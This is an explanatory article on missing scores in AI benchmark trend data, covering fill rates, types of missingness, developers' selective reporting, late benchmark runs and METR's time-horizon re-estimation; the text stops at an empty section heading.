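# Missing scores in AI benchmark trend data: closed models, backfilling and imputation

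## What a table of benchmark results looks like and how empty it is

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run benchmarks on each new AI model to show what it can do, and outside researchers run them to check the developers' figures and compare models from different companies. Some researchers also collect years of results in one table to estimate how fast AI is improving. Most of that table is empty because hardly anyone goes back to run a 2026 test on a 2023 model, developers seldom report old tests for new models, and some models are available only to the company that built them. Anyone who uses the table to estimate a trend has to decide how to handle the missing scores.

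### Benchmarks, scores and models

On most benchmarks a model's score is the percentage of tasks it gets right. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems to fix from real software projects. A few benchmarks use another scale, such as the Elo ratings used in chess, which is awkward to combine with percentages. The research group Epoch AI leaves these benchmarks out of its composite index for that reason, according to its *FAQ*.

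The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark, depending on the prompt, the settings and the software that runs the test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI ran the benchmark on it 16 times and got an average of 55%. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a wider gap for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Two evaluators using different testing software published scores of 63.7 and 48.8. Recorded scores therefore contain measurement error, which is a separate problem from missing scores.

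Every benchmark also has a floor and a ceiling, the lowest and highest scores it gives in practice, and these need not be 0% and 100%. Random guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right on average, so the floor of GPQA Diamond is about 25%. (A few weak models score even lower, because an answer in the wrong format earns nothing; Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat.) Faulty questions bring the ceiling down. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which puts its ceiling at about 57%. Epoch AI corrects for both limits before it combines scores:

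rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a raw score of 55% on GPQA Diamond becomes (55 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 40%.

Rescaling cannot restore differences that the benchmark never measured. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Because scores near 0% or 100% carry so little information, Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90% (Epoch AI, *Methodology*).

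A benchmark is saturated once the best models score close to its maximum. Epoch AI says this usually takes one to three years, and Ho and colleagues write of years or even months. Researchers respond by building harder tests, and there are now many of them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for 8 July announced 13 more benchmarks for the group's collection, after nine in June. No single benchmark stays useful long enough to cover several years of progress, so people who study long trends combine many of them.

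A closed model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are not public, so outsiders can test it only with the developer's permission or through the developer's paid service. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and run any benchmark on it, including benchmarks released after the model.

Most studies of progress look at the frontier, meaning the models that were the most capable on record when released. The analyst plots capability against release date and fits a straight line, the trend line, whose slope is the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year on their own scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A difference of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite of many benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and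 GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on this index since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before they answer. The figure for models without such reasoning is 6 points a year. All of these slopes were estimated from tables in which far more scores are missing than present.

### The score table and its fill rate

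A score table has one row per model and one column per benchmark, and each cell is for one model's score on one benchmark. The fill rate is the share of cells that hold a score, so a table with *n* scores for *M* models and *B* benchmarks has a fill rate of *n* / (*M* × *B*).

The table behind the estimate of 0.55 units a year covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A score appears in 1,324 of its 6,802 cells, or about 19%, and a typical model has seven scores. Ho and colleagues had already dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

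In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built a larger collection for BenchPress, their tool for predicting missing scores from recorded ones. They started with the announcements and technical reports of a few well-known models, added every other model those documents mentioned, and repeated this with the added models until they found no new names. Then they filled what gaps they could from public leaderboards. In May 2026, 7.6% of the cells in the resulting table had scores.

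| Collection | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 | 38 | 1,324 | 19% |
| BenchPress, May 2026, raw | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| BenchPress, May 2026, filtered | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| BenchPress, August 2026, before filtering | 283 | 712 | 8,713 | 4.3% |
| BenchPress, August 2026, filtered | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |

Filtering makes the tables fuller without adding any test results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged near-duplicate rows and columns, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least eight models, repeating these two rules until they removed nothing more. This tripled the fill rate but cut more than half the models, more than half the benchmarks and 1,889 scores. Raising the minimum from eight to 16 models per benchmark increases the fill rate to 47.6% and shrinks the table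 to 53 models and 53 benchmarks. If the minimum per model also rises to 20 scores, no models or benchmarks remain.

This trade-off is reasonable for BenchPress, because its prediction error stays much the same across these thresholds. It is worse for studying a long trend, because the models with the fewest scores may be the earliest ones. Epoch AI's index, for example, covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, but Epoch AI excludes every model from before 2023 because the data are too sparse.

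Collecting more results does not necessarily make the table fuller. Between May and August 2026, the number of scores in the BenchPress collection nearly doubled, but the number of cells more than tripled, so the fill rate fell. Each new benchmark adds a cell for every model already in the table, and most of those cells stay empty.

The fill rate also depends on what the compiler counts as a row. A September 2026 rebuild of the ECI, which also includes groups of human test-takers, has scores in only about 6% of its cells, partly because it gives each of a model's reasoning-effort settings its own row. Epoch AI combines the settings into one row and keeps the best score on each benchmark. Every Eval Ever, the public repository that Batzner and colleagues describe, is emptier still. In May 2026 it listed 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, which makes more than 50 million possible cells. It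 held a little over 200,000 results, enough to fill at most about 0.4% of them.

Comparing two models requires scores on the same benchmark, so two tables with the same fill rate can differ in how well they support comparisons. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines this overlap in the part of Every Eval Ever that stores results question by question, which covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks. That part has a fill rate of 15%, and 59% of all pairs of models have no benchmark in common.

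### An invented example

A table small enough to check by hand shows the effects that missing scores can have. It has four models, P, Q, R and S, one from each year from 2023 to 2026, and four benchmarks called Easy, Middle, Hard and Newest. Suppose somebody knows all 16 scores, but only ten are public. The other six are in parentheses.

| Model | Easy | Middle | Hard | Newest | Average of recorded scores | Average of all four |
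|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (2023) | 62 | 27 | (12) | (3) | 44.5 | 26 |
| Q (2024) | 82 | 50 | 27 | (8) | 53 | 42 |
| R (2025) | (92) | 73 | 50 | 18 | 47 | 58 |
| S (2026) | (97) | (88) | 73 | 38 | 55.5 | 74 |

As usual, the old models have recorded scores on the easy tests and the new models on the hard ones. The complete averages climb steadily from 26 to 74, while the averages of the recorded scores go from 44.5 to 53, drop to 47, and end at 55.5. Every recorded score is correct, but a straight line through the recorded averages rises by less than 3 points a year, compared with 16 for the complete averages.

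R appears to fall behind Q because their averages cover different benchmarks. Both models have scores on Middle and Hard, and R is 23 points ahead on each. But Q's average also includes an 82 on Easy, while R's includes an 18 on Newest instead. R gains 46 points on the two shared benchmarks and loses 64 on the third score, so its total is 18 points lower and its average is 47 rather than 53. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. An analyst who used these averages to identify frontier models would conclude that R was never one, although it was the best model in existence when it came out.

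In each column, wherever two successive models both have a score, the later one is ahead by 20 or 23 points. The columns therefore show fast progress that the averages do not. But they cannot replace the averages, because no column covers all four years. The first and last models, P and S, have no benchmark in common, so they cannot be compared directly from this table.

With ten scores in 16 cells, the invented table has a fill rate of 62.5%, well above that of any real collection described here.

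### What an analyst can do about the gaps

The simplest way to handle missing scores is to leave models out. If the analyst keeps only models with at least three scores, and then only benchmarks with at least two, Q and R on Middle and Hard remain. This table has no gaps and correctly puts R ahead of Q, 61.5 to 38.5, but it covers one year of progress instead of three.

Another response is to run the missing tests. Six runs would complete the invented table, provided that P is still available in 2026 and somebody will pay for them. A real table is missing tens of thousands of runs, so evaluators have to choose which ones are worth doing.

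The analyst can also predict the missing scores from the recorded ones, which is called imputation. BenchPress does this by assuming that two numbers per model account for most of that model's results. People use "backfilling" to mean both running an old test late and estimating its result. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse in a table, although only running the test adds a new measurement.

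The last option is to leave the cells empty and fit a statistical model that does not need the missing scores. The ECI does this by estimating every AI model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty from whatever scores exist, so an 18 on Newest can count for more than an 82 on Easy. P and S have no benchmark in common, but the fit can compare them through Q, which shares Easy and Middle with P and Hard with S.

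## Working out why scores are missing

Whether any of these methods gives a fair answer depends on why the scores are missing. If a server crashed mid-run, the lost score was probably typical. If a developer withheld a result it disliked, the missing score is probably low, and filling in a typical value will overrate the model.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what the absence depends on, a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data*. In a score table, let *R* be the pattern of filled and empty cells. Let *O* be all the recorded data, including scores, release dates and prices, and let *U* be the scores that belong in the empty cells.

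| Kind | Condition | Benchmark example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | P(*R* given *O* and *U*) = P(*R*) | A network fault interrupts some runs and nobody repeats them |
| Missing at random | P(*R* given *O* and *U*) = P(*R* given *O*) | Evaluators run a new benchmark only on models released after 2024 |
| Missing not at random | *R* depends on *U* even after allowing for *O* | A developer runs a benchmark and publishes only a good result |

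Few scores go missing as randomly as those lost to network faults. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists slow connections, exceeded rate limits and safety refusals as causes of answers missing completely at random. The first two fit, but refusals are doubtful, because models refuse questions about topics like dangerous chemistry far more often than questions about grammar, and some models refuse more than others.

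The name "missing at random" is misleading, because it covers gaps that follow a strict rule. One rule explains all six gaps in the invented table: evaluators ran Easy on models released in 2023 and 2024, Middle on those from 2023 to 2025, Hard on those from 2024 to 2026, and Newest on those from 2025 and 2026. The scores are therefore missing at random, given the release years. The label means only that a method can get the right answer without a separate model of why each cell is empty, provided it uses the recorded data properly. Averaging the recorded scores does not use them properly, which is why the averages were badly wrong.

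When scores are missing not at random, a method that uses all the recorded scores properly can still be wrong. The recorded scores cannot show whether this is the case, because two tables can agree in every filled cell and differ in the empty ones. Lin and Lin (2026) gathered 5,371 developer-reported scores for *Balance of Benchmarks*, enough to fill 10.3% of their table. They concede that unreported results may differ from reported ones and that they could not identify the process that left cells empty.

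To test the effect of missing scores, researchers deleted scores from a table of results on BIG-bench, an older collection of tasks. The table had been 99.6% full. When the chance of deletion depended strongly on the score, the remaining data gave a less accurate ranking of models than after matched random deletions.

### Which kind each cause belongs to

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2024) lists cost, private systems, limited computing power and incomplete data as reasons for missing scores. These and other common causes can't always be assigned to one of the three kinds of missingness, because the kind often depends on what other information the analyst has recorded.

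| Cause | Usual kind | When it becomes "not at random" |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark came out after the model | At random, given release dates | Evaluators go back only to the old models they expect to do well |
| The evaluator expected a score near zero | At random, if the expectation came from recorded scores | The expectation came from a private trial |
| The run cost too much | At random, given prices and the length of the test | The record lacks prices, and expensive models are more capable |
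| The developer withheld a poor result | Not at random | Always |
| Nobody asked for the score | At random, given how popular the model and benchmark are | Interest followed private knowledge of how good the model was |

In the invented table, an evaluator who sees that P got 27 on Middle might reasonably skip Hard. The 27 is on record, so an analyst can allow for it. Suppose instead that the evaluator tried 20 questions from Hard on P, found that it got almost none right and gave up without publishing anything. The table would have the same gap, but the cause would be P's poor performance on Hard, which the analyst can't see.

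Cost can bias a table in the opposite direction. If evaluators on a small budget skip the most expensive models, and those models are also the best, the missing scores will be higher than the recorded ones. Adding a column of prices to the table largely solves this problem.

Scores missing because "nobody asked" are close to missing completely at random only if attention is unrelated to capability, which is rarely true. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented in their collection. Film ratings show the same pattern, with most of the data coming from well-known films and active users. Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025) use such ratings in *N²-Bench*, a set of tests for methods that fill in incomplete tables. They note that two standard methods have mathematical guarantees for data missing completely at random but fail in practice when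 the gaps depend on recorded values or hidden factors.

### How much selective reporting can inflate scores

Suppose a model scores 80, 70 and 40 on three benchmarks and its developer leaves out the 40. The published scores average 75, but all three average 63. If the third benchmark is hard and models of this level usually get 40 on it, a method that accounts for difficulty can still place the model correctly from the other two scores. But if such models usually get 60, the developer has hidden a weakness that can't be inferred from the other two scores.

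So the damage depends on how far the hidden scores fall below expectation. Suppose results scatter around expectation in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, and developers publish only those above it. The average published score is then too high by

5 × √(2/π) ≈ 5 × 0.8 = 4 points.

If developers hide only half of their disappointing results, two-thirds of the published scores are above expectation and one-third below, and the average error falls sharply, to about 1.3 points.

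A developer can gain more by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best. With the same 5-point scatter, the best of ten equally good versions scores 7.7 points (about 1.54 standard deviations) too high on average. This selection leaves no empty cells in the table, because the rejected versions have no rows.

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On an Elo scale, a model with that lead over another is expected to win about 64% of votes between them. Trials on the real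 site also raised the best score, even when the versions were identical or nearly identical.

### What developers report and leave out

Several recent studies count which results developers publish, and the clearest differences are between subjects. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), finds that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench, but few report results on safety or fairness tests. The trade publication AI News describes the chapter's table of safety and responsibility benchmarks as mostly empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of those benchmarks.

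Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared how 186 release reports from developers and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders, covered social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* describes the developers' reporting as sparse, and as declining on bias and environmental impact. In interviews, developers said they gave some disclosures, such as those about costs and data sources, low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

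Gaps also appear within capability testing. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the main results tables for four recent Chinese models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They looked for seven families of benchmarks that test how well a model handles very long inputs. All 28 possible entries (four models, seven families) were missing, although every developer reported SWE-bench and tests of work in a browser or a terminal. DeepSeek reported a result on one of the seven families, LongBench, but in a separate table for the base version of its model.

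The same researchers then tested the four models on school mathematics problems placed within long texts. When the surrounding text consisted of other unanswered questions, moving the problem from the end to the middle cut accuracy by 16 to 56 points. When it consisted of worked solutions, three of the four models still performed well even at the greatest length. The models did have weaknesses in the unreported area, but the researchers had designed this test themselves, so the results are not evidence that the developers knew of the weaknesses and chose not to report them.

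Developers also leave out benchmarks on which their models would do very well. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores in the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. MMLU is close to saturated, with several leading models already above 90. The study interprets "not reported" as often a deliberate choice rather than a sign of poor performance, but allows that cost or marketing may also explain it. If saturation is the reason, the missing scores are high. The number of omissions is therefore weak evidence of the size, or even the direction, of the bias.

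### Comparing reported with unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues looked for selection effects in the data behind their trend estimate. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had ever published a result on it, then checked whether models seem more capable on those benchmarks than on the others.

The unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. This left nine reported benchmarks, and the researchers chose the ten unreported benchmarks that covered the most models. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, with one benchmark included in both to keep the two scales comparable. After they repeated this with different shared benchmarks, they found that capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported group.

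Ho and colleagues tested whether a random division of the benchmarks would produce a gap this large by splitting them at random 100 times for each choice of shared benchmark. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so they concluded that they had no statistically significant evidence of developers optimizing for benchmarks or reporting strategically.

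They describe 0.12 units as a sixth of a year's progress, but at their own rate of 0.55 units a year it is more than a fifth (0.12 / 0.55 = 0.22 years, or about 11 weeks).

The result does not rule out selection, because random halves of only nineteen benchmarks differ a good deal by chance. If those chance gaps are roughly normal, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that a gap would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to five months of progress, to pass the usual significance threshold. The test could easily have missed a smaller effect.

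The grouping is also too coarse to isolate selective reporting. If one developer has published a single result on a benchmark, every model's score on that benchmark goes in the reported group. Epoch AI itself runs three of the nine reported benchmarks: FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Developers don't control whether those results appear, but they can still train a model for a particular benchmark, which raises its score there more than on others. Targeted training and selective reporting both raise scores on the reported benchmarks, so even a large, significant gap would not have shown which of them caused it.

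Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick the results they publish. Its reply is that its own runs and the independent leaderboards it uses publish scores whatever the outcome, which reduces the effect. This is a good answer for the cells that those sources cover. But Epoch AI also added a set of older benchmarks with scores from developers' own reports, and the early part of a long trend leans on old benchmarks. Its testing concentrates on models that might be at the frontier, and models with too few results stay out of the index. Expected performance therefore still influences which models the index covers, even if nobody hides a score. (A constant inflation would leave the slope of a trend unchanged; one that grows or shrinks over time would not.)

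### Who produced each score

Selective reporting is harder to measure because two parties have seldom tested the same model on the same benchmark. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them. In 94 of the 181 groups of scores where several organizations had published the same measure, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences are ordinary noise, since the threshold doesn't account for the size of the test. Results from developers alone were most common for agentic benchmarks, which test multi-step work with tools, and rare for safety benchmarks.

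BenchPress shows how hard it can be to tell where scores come from. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that roughly half of the scores they retained come from a source other than the model's developer, but their chart of the filtered table attributes roughly four in five scores to the developer's own materials. The paper does not reconcile the two figures.

The figure of half comes before the description of filtering, so the two figures may describe different sets of scores. But filtering alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because both figures could be right only if about nine in ten of the 1,889 scores it removed came from outside sources.

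More probably, the chart groups scores by the type of document they came from, while the text groups them by who published the document. Launch announcements usually list rivals' scores beside those of the new model. When OpenAI publishes a score for a Google model, the document comes from a model provider, but not the one that made the model. On this reading, about half of the scores are developers' figures for their own models, about 30% come from rivals' documents, and about 20% come from leaderboards and other collections. The chart's caption does not include this explanation, but anyone can check it using the released data, which include a web address for every score.

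When a developer reports a score for a rival's model, it may have copied the number from the rival's own report instead of measuring it independently. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviews 40 technical reports on open-weight language models. Twenty-two of them took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and only eight reran the other models under one setup. Third-party evaluations were also rare, appearing in only eight of the 40 reports.

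BenchPress also favors developers' figures by design. Where sources disagree, Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the release announcement, then the developer's other documents, and leaderboards last. They acknowledge that developers' scores may be optimistic. The rejected values stay in the data, so an analyst can reverse the order and see what changes. Their sample record for GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, uses the score of 100 from OpenAI's announcement and keeps a 99 from a model card as an unused value.

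### Recording reasons and sources

An analyst can start by writing a reason in each empty cell. A short list of codes is enough: the benchmark did not exist yet, the score would have been near the floor or ceiling, the run cost too much, outsiders had no access to the model, the developer withheld the result, or the reason is unknown. Release dates alone show whether the first code applies. "Withheld" needs evidence, such as a statement that the developer ran the test, and many cells will have to stay "unknown".

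An unknown cell is more suspicious when the developer reported the benchmark for its previous model but not for the new one, even though rivals still report it and no model scores near the maximum. Saturation is then a poor explanation for the missing score. The analyst should mark such cells and later check whether the conclusions still hold if the missing scores are low.

The next step is to compare tested and untested models on something known about both. In the invented table, P has no score on Hard and is weaker than the models that took it, with 27 on Middle against an average of 61.5 for Q and R. R has no score on Easy and is stronger than the models that took it, with 73 on Middle against an average of 38.5 for P and Q. These scores are plainly not missing completely at random, and dropping the incomplete rows would distort the comparison.

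Sometimes a check for patterns in the missing scores finds none. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which the company Hugging Face ran the same tests on thousands of open-weight models. Of 4,576 models, 181 had incomplete results. Kearns found no relationship between the gaps and model size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped those models. This was reasonable because they made up only 4% of the total and Hugging Face, not the developers, had run the tests. Finding no pattern would be less reassuring in a table of scores from developers' announcements, because a developer can withhold one bad score for a model that otherwise looks normal.

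For each score in the table, the analyst should also record who ran the test, who published the result, and whether the publisher would have released a bad one. A web address alone does not show who ran the test. If a score comes from a comparison table, the analyst should trace it to the original run. Otherwise, the same measurement may be entered twice and mistaken for independent confirmation.

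## Running the missing tests on older and newer models

The most direct way to fill in a missing score is to run the test. Evaluators can run a new benchmark on older models to extend its trend back in time, or run an old benchmark on newer models to bring its trend up to date.

Running a new benchmark on old models shows whether later models improved on them. In the invented table, Newest has recorded scores only for R (18) and S (38), so nobody can tell whether R's 18 was an advance on 2024 or about what Q would have scored. Running the test on Q gives an 8, which shows that R did better. Early scores also help show whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports no speed-up after the first reasoning models on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. But the scores cover only about a year before those models, so the analysis could easily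 have missed a real change.

Running an old benchmark on new models makes it possible to compare the latest models in a series directly with the earliest. If S, the last model, is run on Middle, its score of 88 can be compared with the 27 scored by P, the first.

### Choosing which tests to run

Some of the six runs missing from the invented table would be more useful than others. Running P on Hard or Newest, or S on Easy or Middle, would give P and S a benchmark in common. Running R on Easy or Q on Newest would only strengthen existing links.

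The expected score matters too, because results near 0% or 100% are a poor guide to how far apart two models are. The logit, the logarithm of score/(100 − score), stretches out differences at the extremes. For a test of *N* independent questions on which a model gets a fraction *p* right, the standard error in logits is about

1 / √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

On a 100-question test this is 0.20 at a score of 50%, 0.31 at 12% or 88%, and 0.59 at 3% or 97%. The best runs are therefore P on Hard (12%) and S on Middle (88%). P on Newest (3%) and S on Easy (97%) would need about 3.6 times as many questions to be equally precise. If P's developer has withdrawn it, S on Middle is the obvious choice.

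Evaluators can often guess the missing scores well enough to choose which tests to run first. R got 73 on Middle, and S beat R by 23 points on Hard and 20 on Newest, so S should get around 90 on Middle and more on Easy. In a real table, an evaluator can look for groups of models with few benchmarks in common, list the runs that would connect them, and start with those whose expected scores are between about 10% and 90%. Running a statistically chosen subset of the questions makes each run cheaper.

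### How METR runs an evaluation

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has documented its late runs in unusual detail. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimate it by fitting a curve to each model's results:

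P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

In this formula, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half. The researchers fit each model separately, so adding a model later leaves the existing horizons unchanged. They then fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date to find how long horizons take to double.

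METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff test a new model. They first run it on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results to it, and to fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run each task in a larger, separate set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check for cheating and for runs that needed a larger budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The runs could finish in about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and tasks need repairs.

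Running the missing tests can take a lot of computing time. Kwa and colleagues used the equivalent of roughly 50,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, to run their models, including preliminary experiments. That averages about 3,000 hours for each of 16 models.

Repeated runs reduce random error only on tasks where the outcome varies. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. After a few runs per task, an evaluator will often learn more by adding tasks than by repeating the same ones.

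The evaluator also has to decide how much help to give an old model. Giving every model the same tools, prompts and reasoning budget makes the comparison simple, but it can penalize old models for unfamiliar formats. Tuning the setup for each model brings its score closer to the best it can achieve, although a 2023 model may then benefit from techniques invented later. Either choice is defensible if the evaluator records it, but tuning only the new models exaggerates progress.

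Kwa and colleagues did something close to this on a small scale. They tested most models with a basic scaffold that carries out one command from the model at each step. OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview did poorly with tools and feedback, so the researchers gave them different scaffolds. The one for o1 has the model propose six actions, score them twice and take the best. The researchers tested GPT-4 only with the basic scaffold.

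Each result also needs an exact model version and a run date, separate from the release date. For example, METR (2026) published observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot of the model. The release date belongs on the trend chart, and the run date helps an analyst work out which version of the tasks and software produced the score.

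### Old models on new tasks

Very old models score zero on most modern agent tasks, and a zero doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. To measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Their other 104 tasks take people one minute to 30 hours.

GPT-2, released in 2019, did not run on those 104 tasks because its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was too short for the scaffold. The researchers imputed a score of zero for each task instead of measuring it. They justified this by running a version of GPT-3, a far more capable model, which scored zero on the same tasks. Removing GPT-2's imputed zeros had a negligible effect on their results, which is unsurprising because GPT-2's horizon is two seconds and its fitted curve already predicts almost certain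 failure on much longer tasks.

The GPT-3 zeros are real measurements of a substitute model. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so the researchers ran davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted their scores at the originals' release dates. If the substitutes were better than the originals, the early horizons are too high and the long-term trend is too shallow.

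Some of GPT-3's failures also had more to do with tool use than programming. In one run, davinci-002 used the wrong format for a tool command even after a reminder from the scaffold. The zero is a fair score for the model as an agent in that scaffold, but a person entering its commands by hand might have got further.

### New models on old tasks

A new model may have seen an old benchmark's questions in training, which would inflate its score when the missing test is run. Models trained before the benchmark existed cannot have seen the questions, so filling in scores for both can make the trend too steep.

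METR keeps most of its tasks private, but 34 of the 228 in the set it introduced in January 2026 are public. An analysis on METR's site recalculated the models' horizons from private tasks alone. Most horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to a little over seven. Almost all of that difference came from RE-Bench, a group of five public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized these five. Claude Opus 4.6 does well on optimization problems in general, so the more likely explanation is that a few tasks had a large influence on the estimate.

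New models also reach the tests' ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the tasks could hardly distinguish between models at that level. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the new set nearly saturated weeks after its release. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on just 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not find one.

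*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performs without writing out its reasoning, and finds scores of at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks. To get a rough time horizon estimate despite these high scores, the paper adds ten imaginary benchmarks whose tasks would take humans two to 96 hours, and assumes Astra would score zero on each. These zeros have less support than GPT-2's, because nobody can check them by running an imaginary test on a stronger model.

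METR extended its tests again in November 2026, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The additions include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### METR's re-estimation of January 2026

The earlier revision, in January 2026, shows how much new tasks and late runs can change a trend. METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73, so only 102 of the new total of 228 were unchanged. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It also switched from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

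METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had horizons. It left out the rest because they were no longer publicly available, needed major changes to the scaffold (as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did), or had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to affect the trend. METR ran two of the 14, a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old software just before those models were retired.

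METR's announcement gives old and new horizons for seven models:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

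The horizons of the two oldest models fell and those of the five newer ones rose, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days, so horizons grew 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. The doubling time fell by about 20%, which METR calls 20% faster progress, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weak evidence that the long trend is robust, because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and points at the end of a line strongly affect its slope.

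Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon, reasoning that an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. In the revision, however, the horizons of old and new models moved in opposite directions, which changes the slope. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about two and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Both GPT-4 horizons are in this range, where a small change in the success rate can move the estimate a long way, and this may help explain the large falls for GPT-4.

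### Separating the causes

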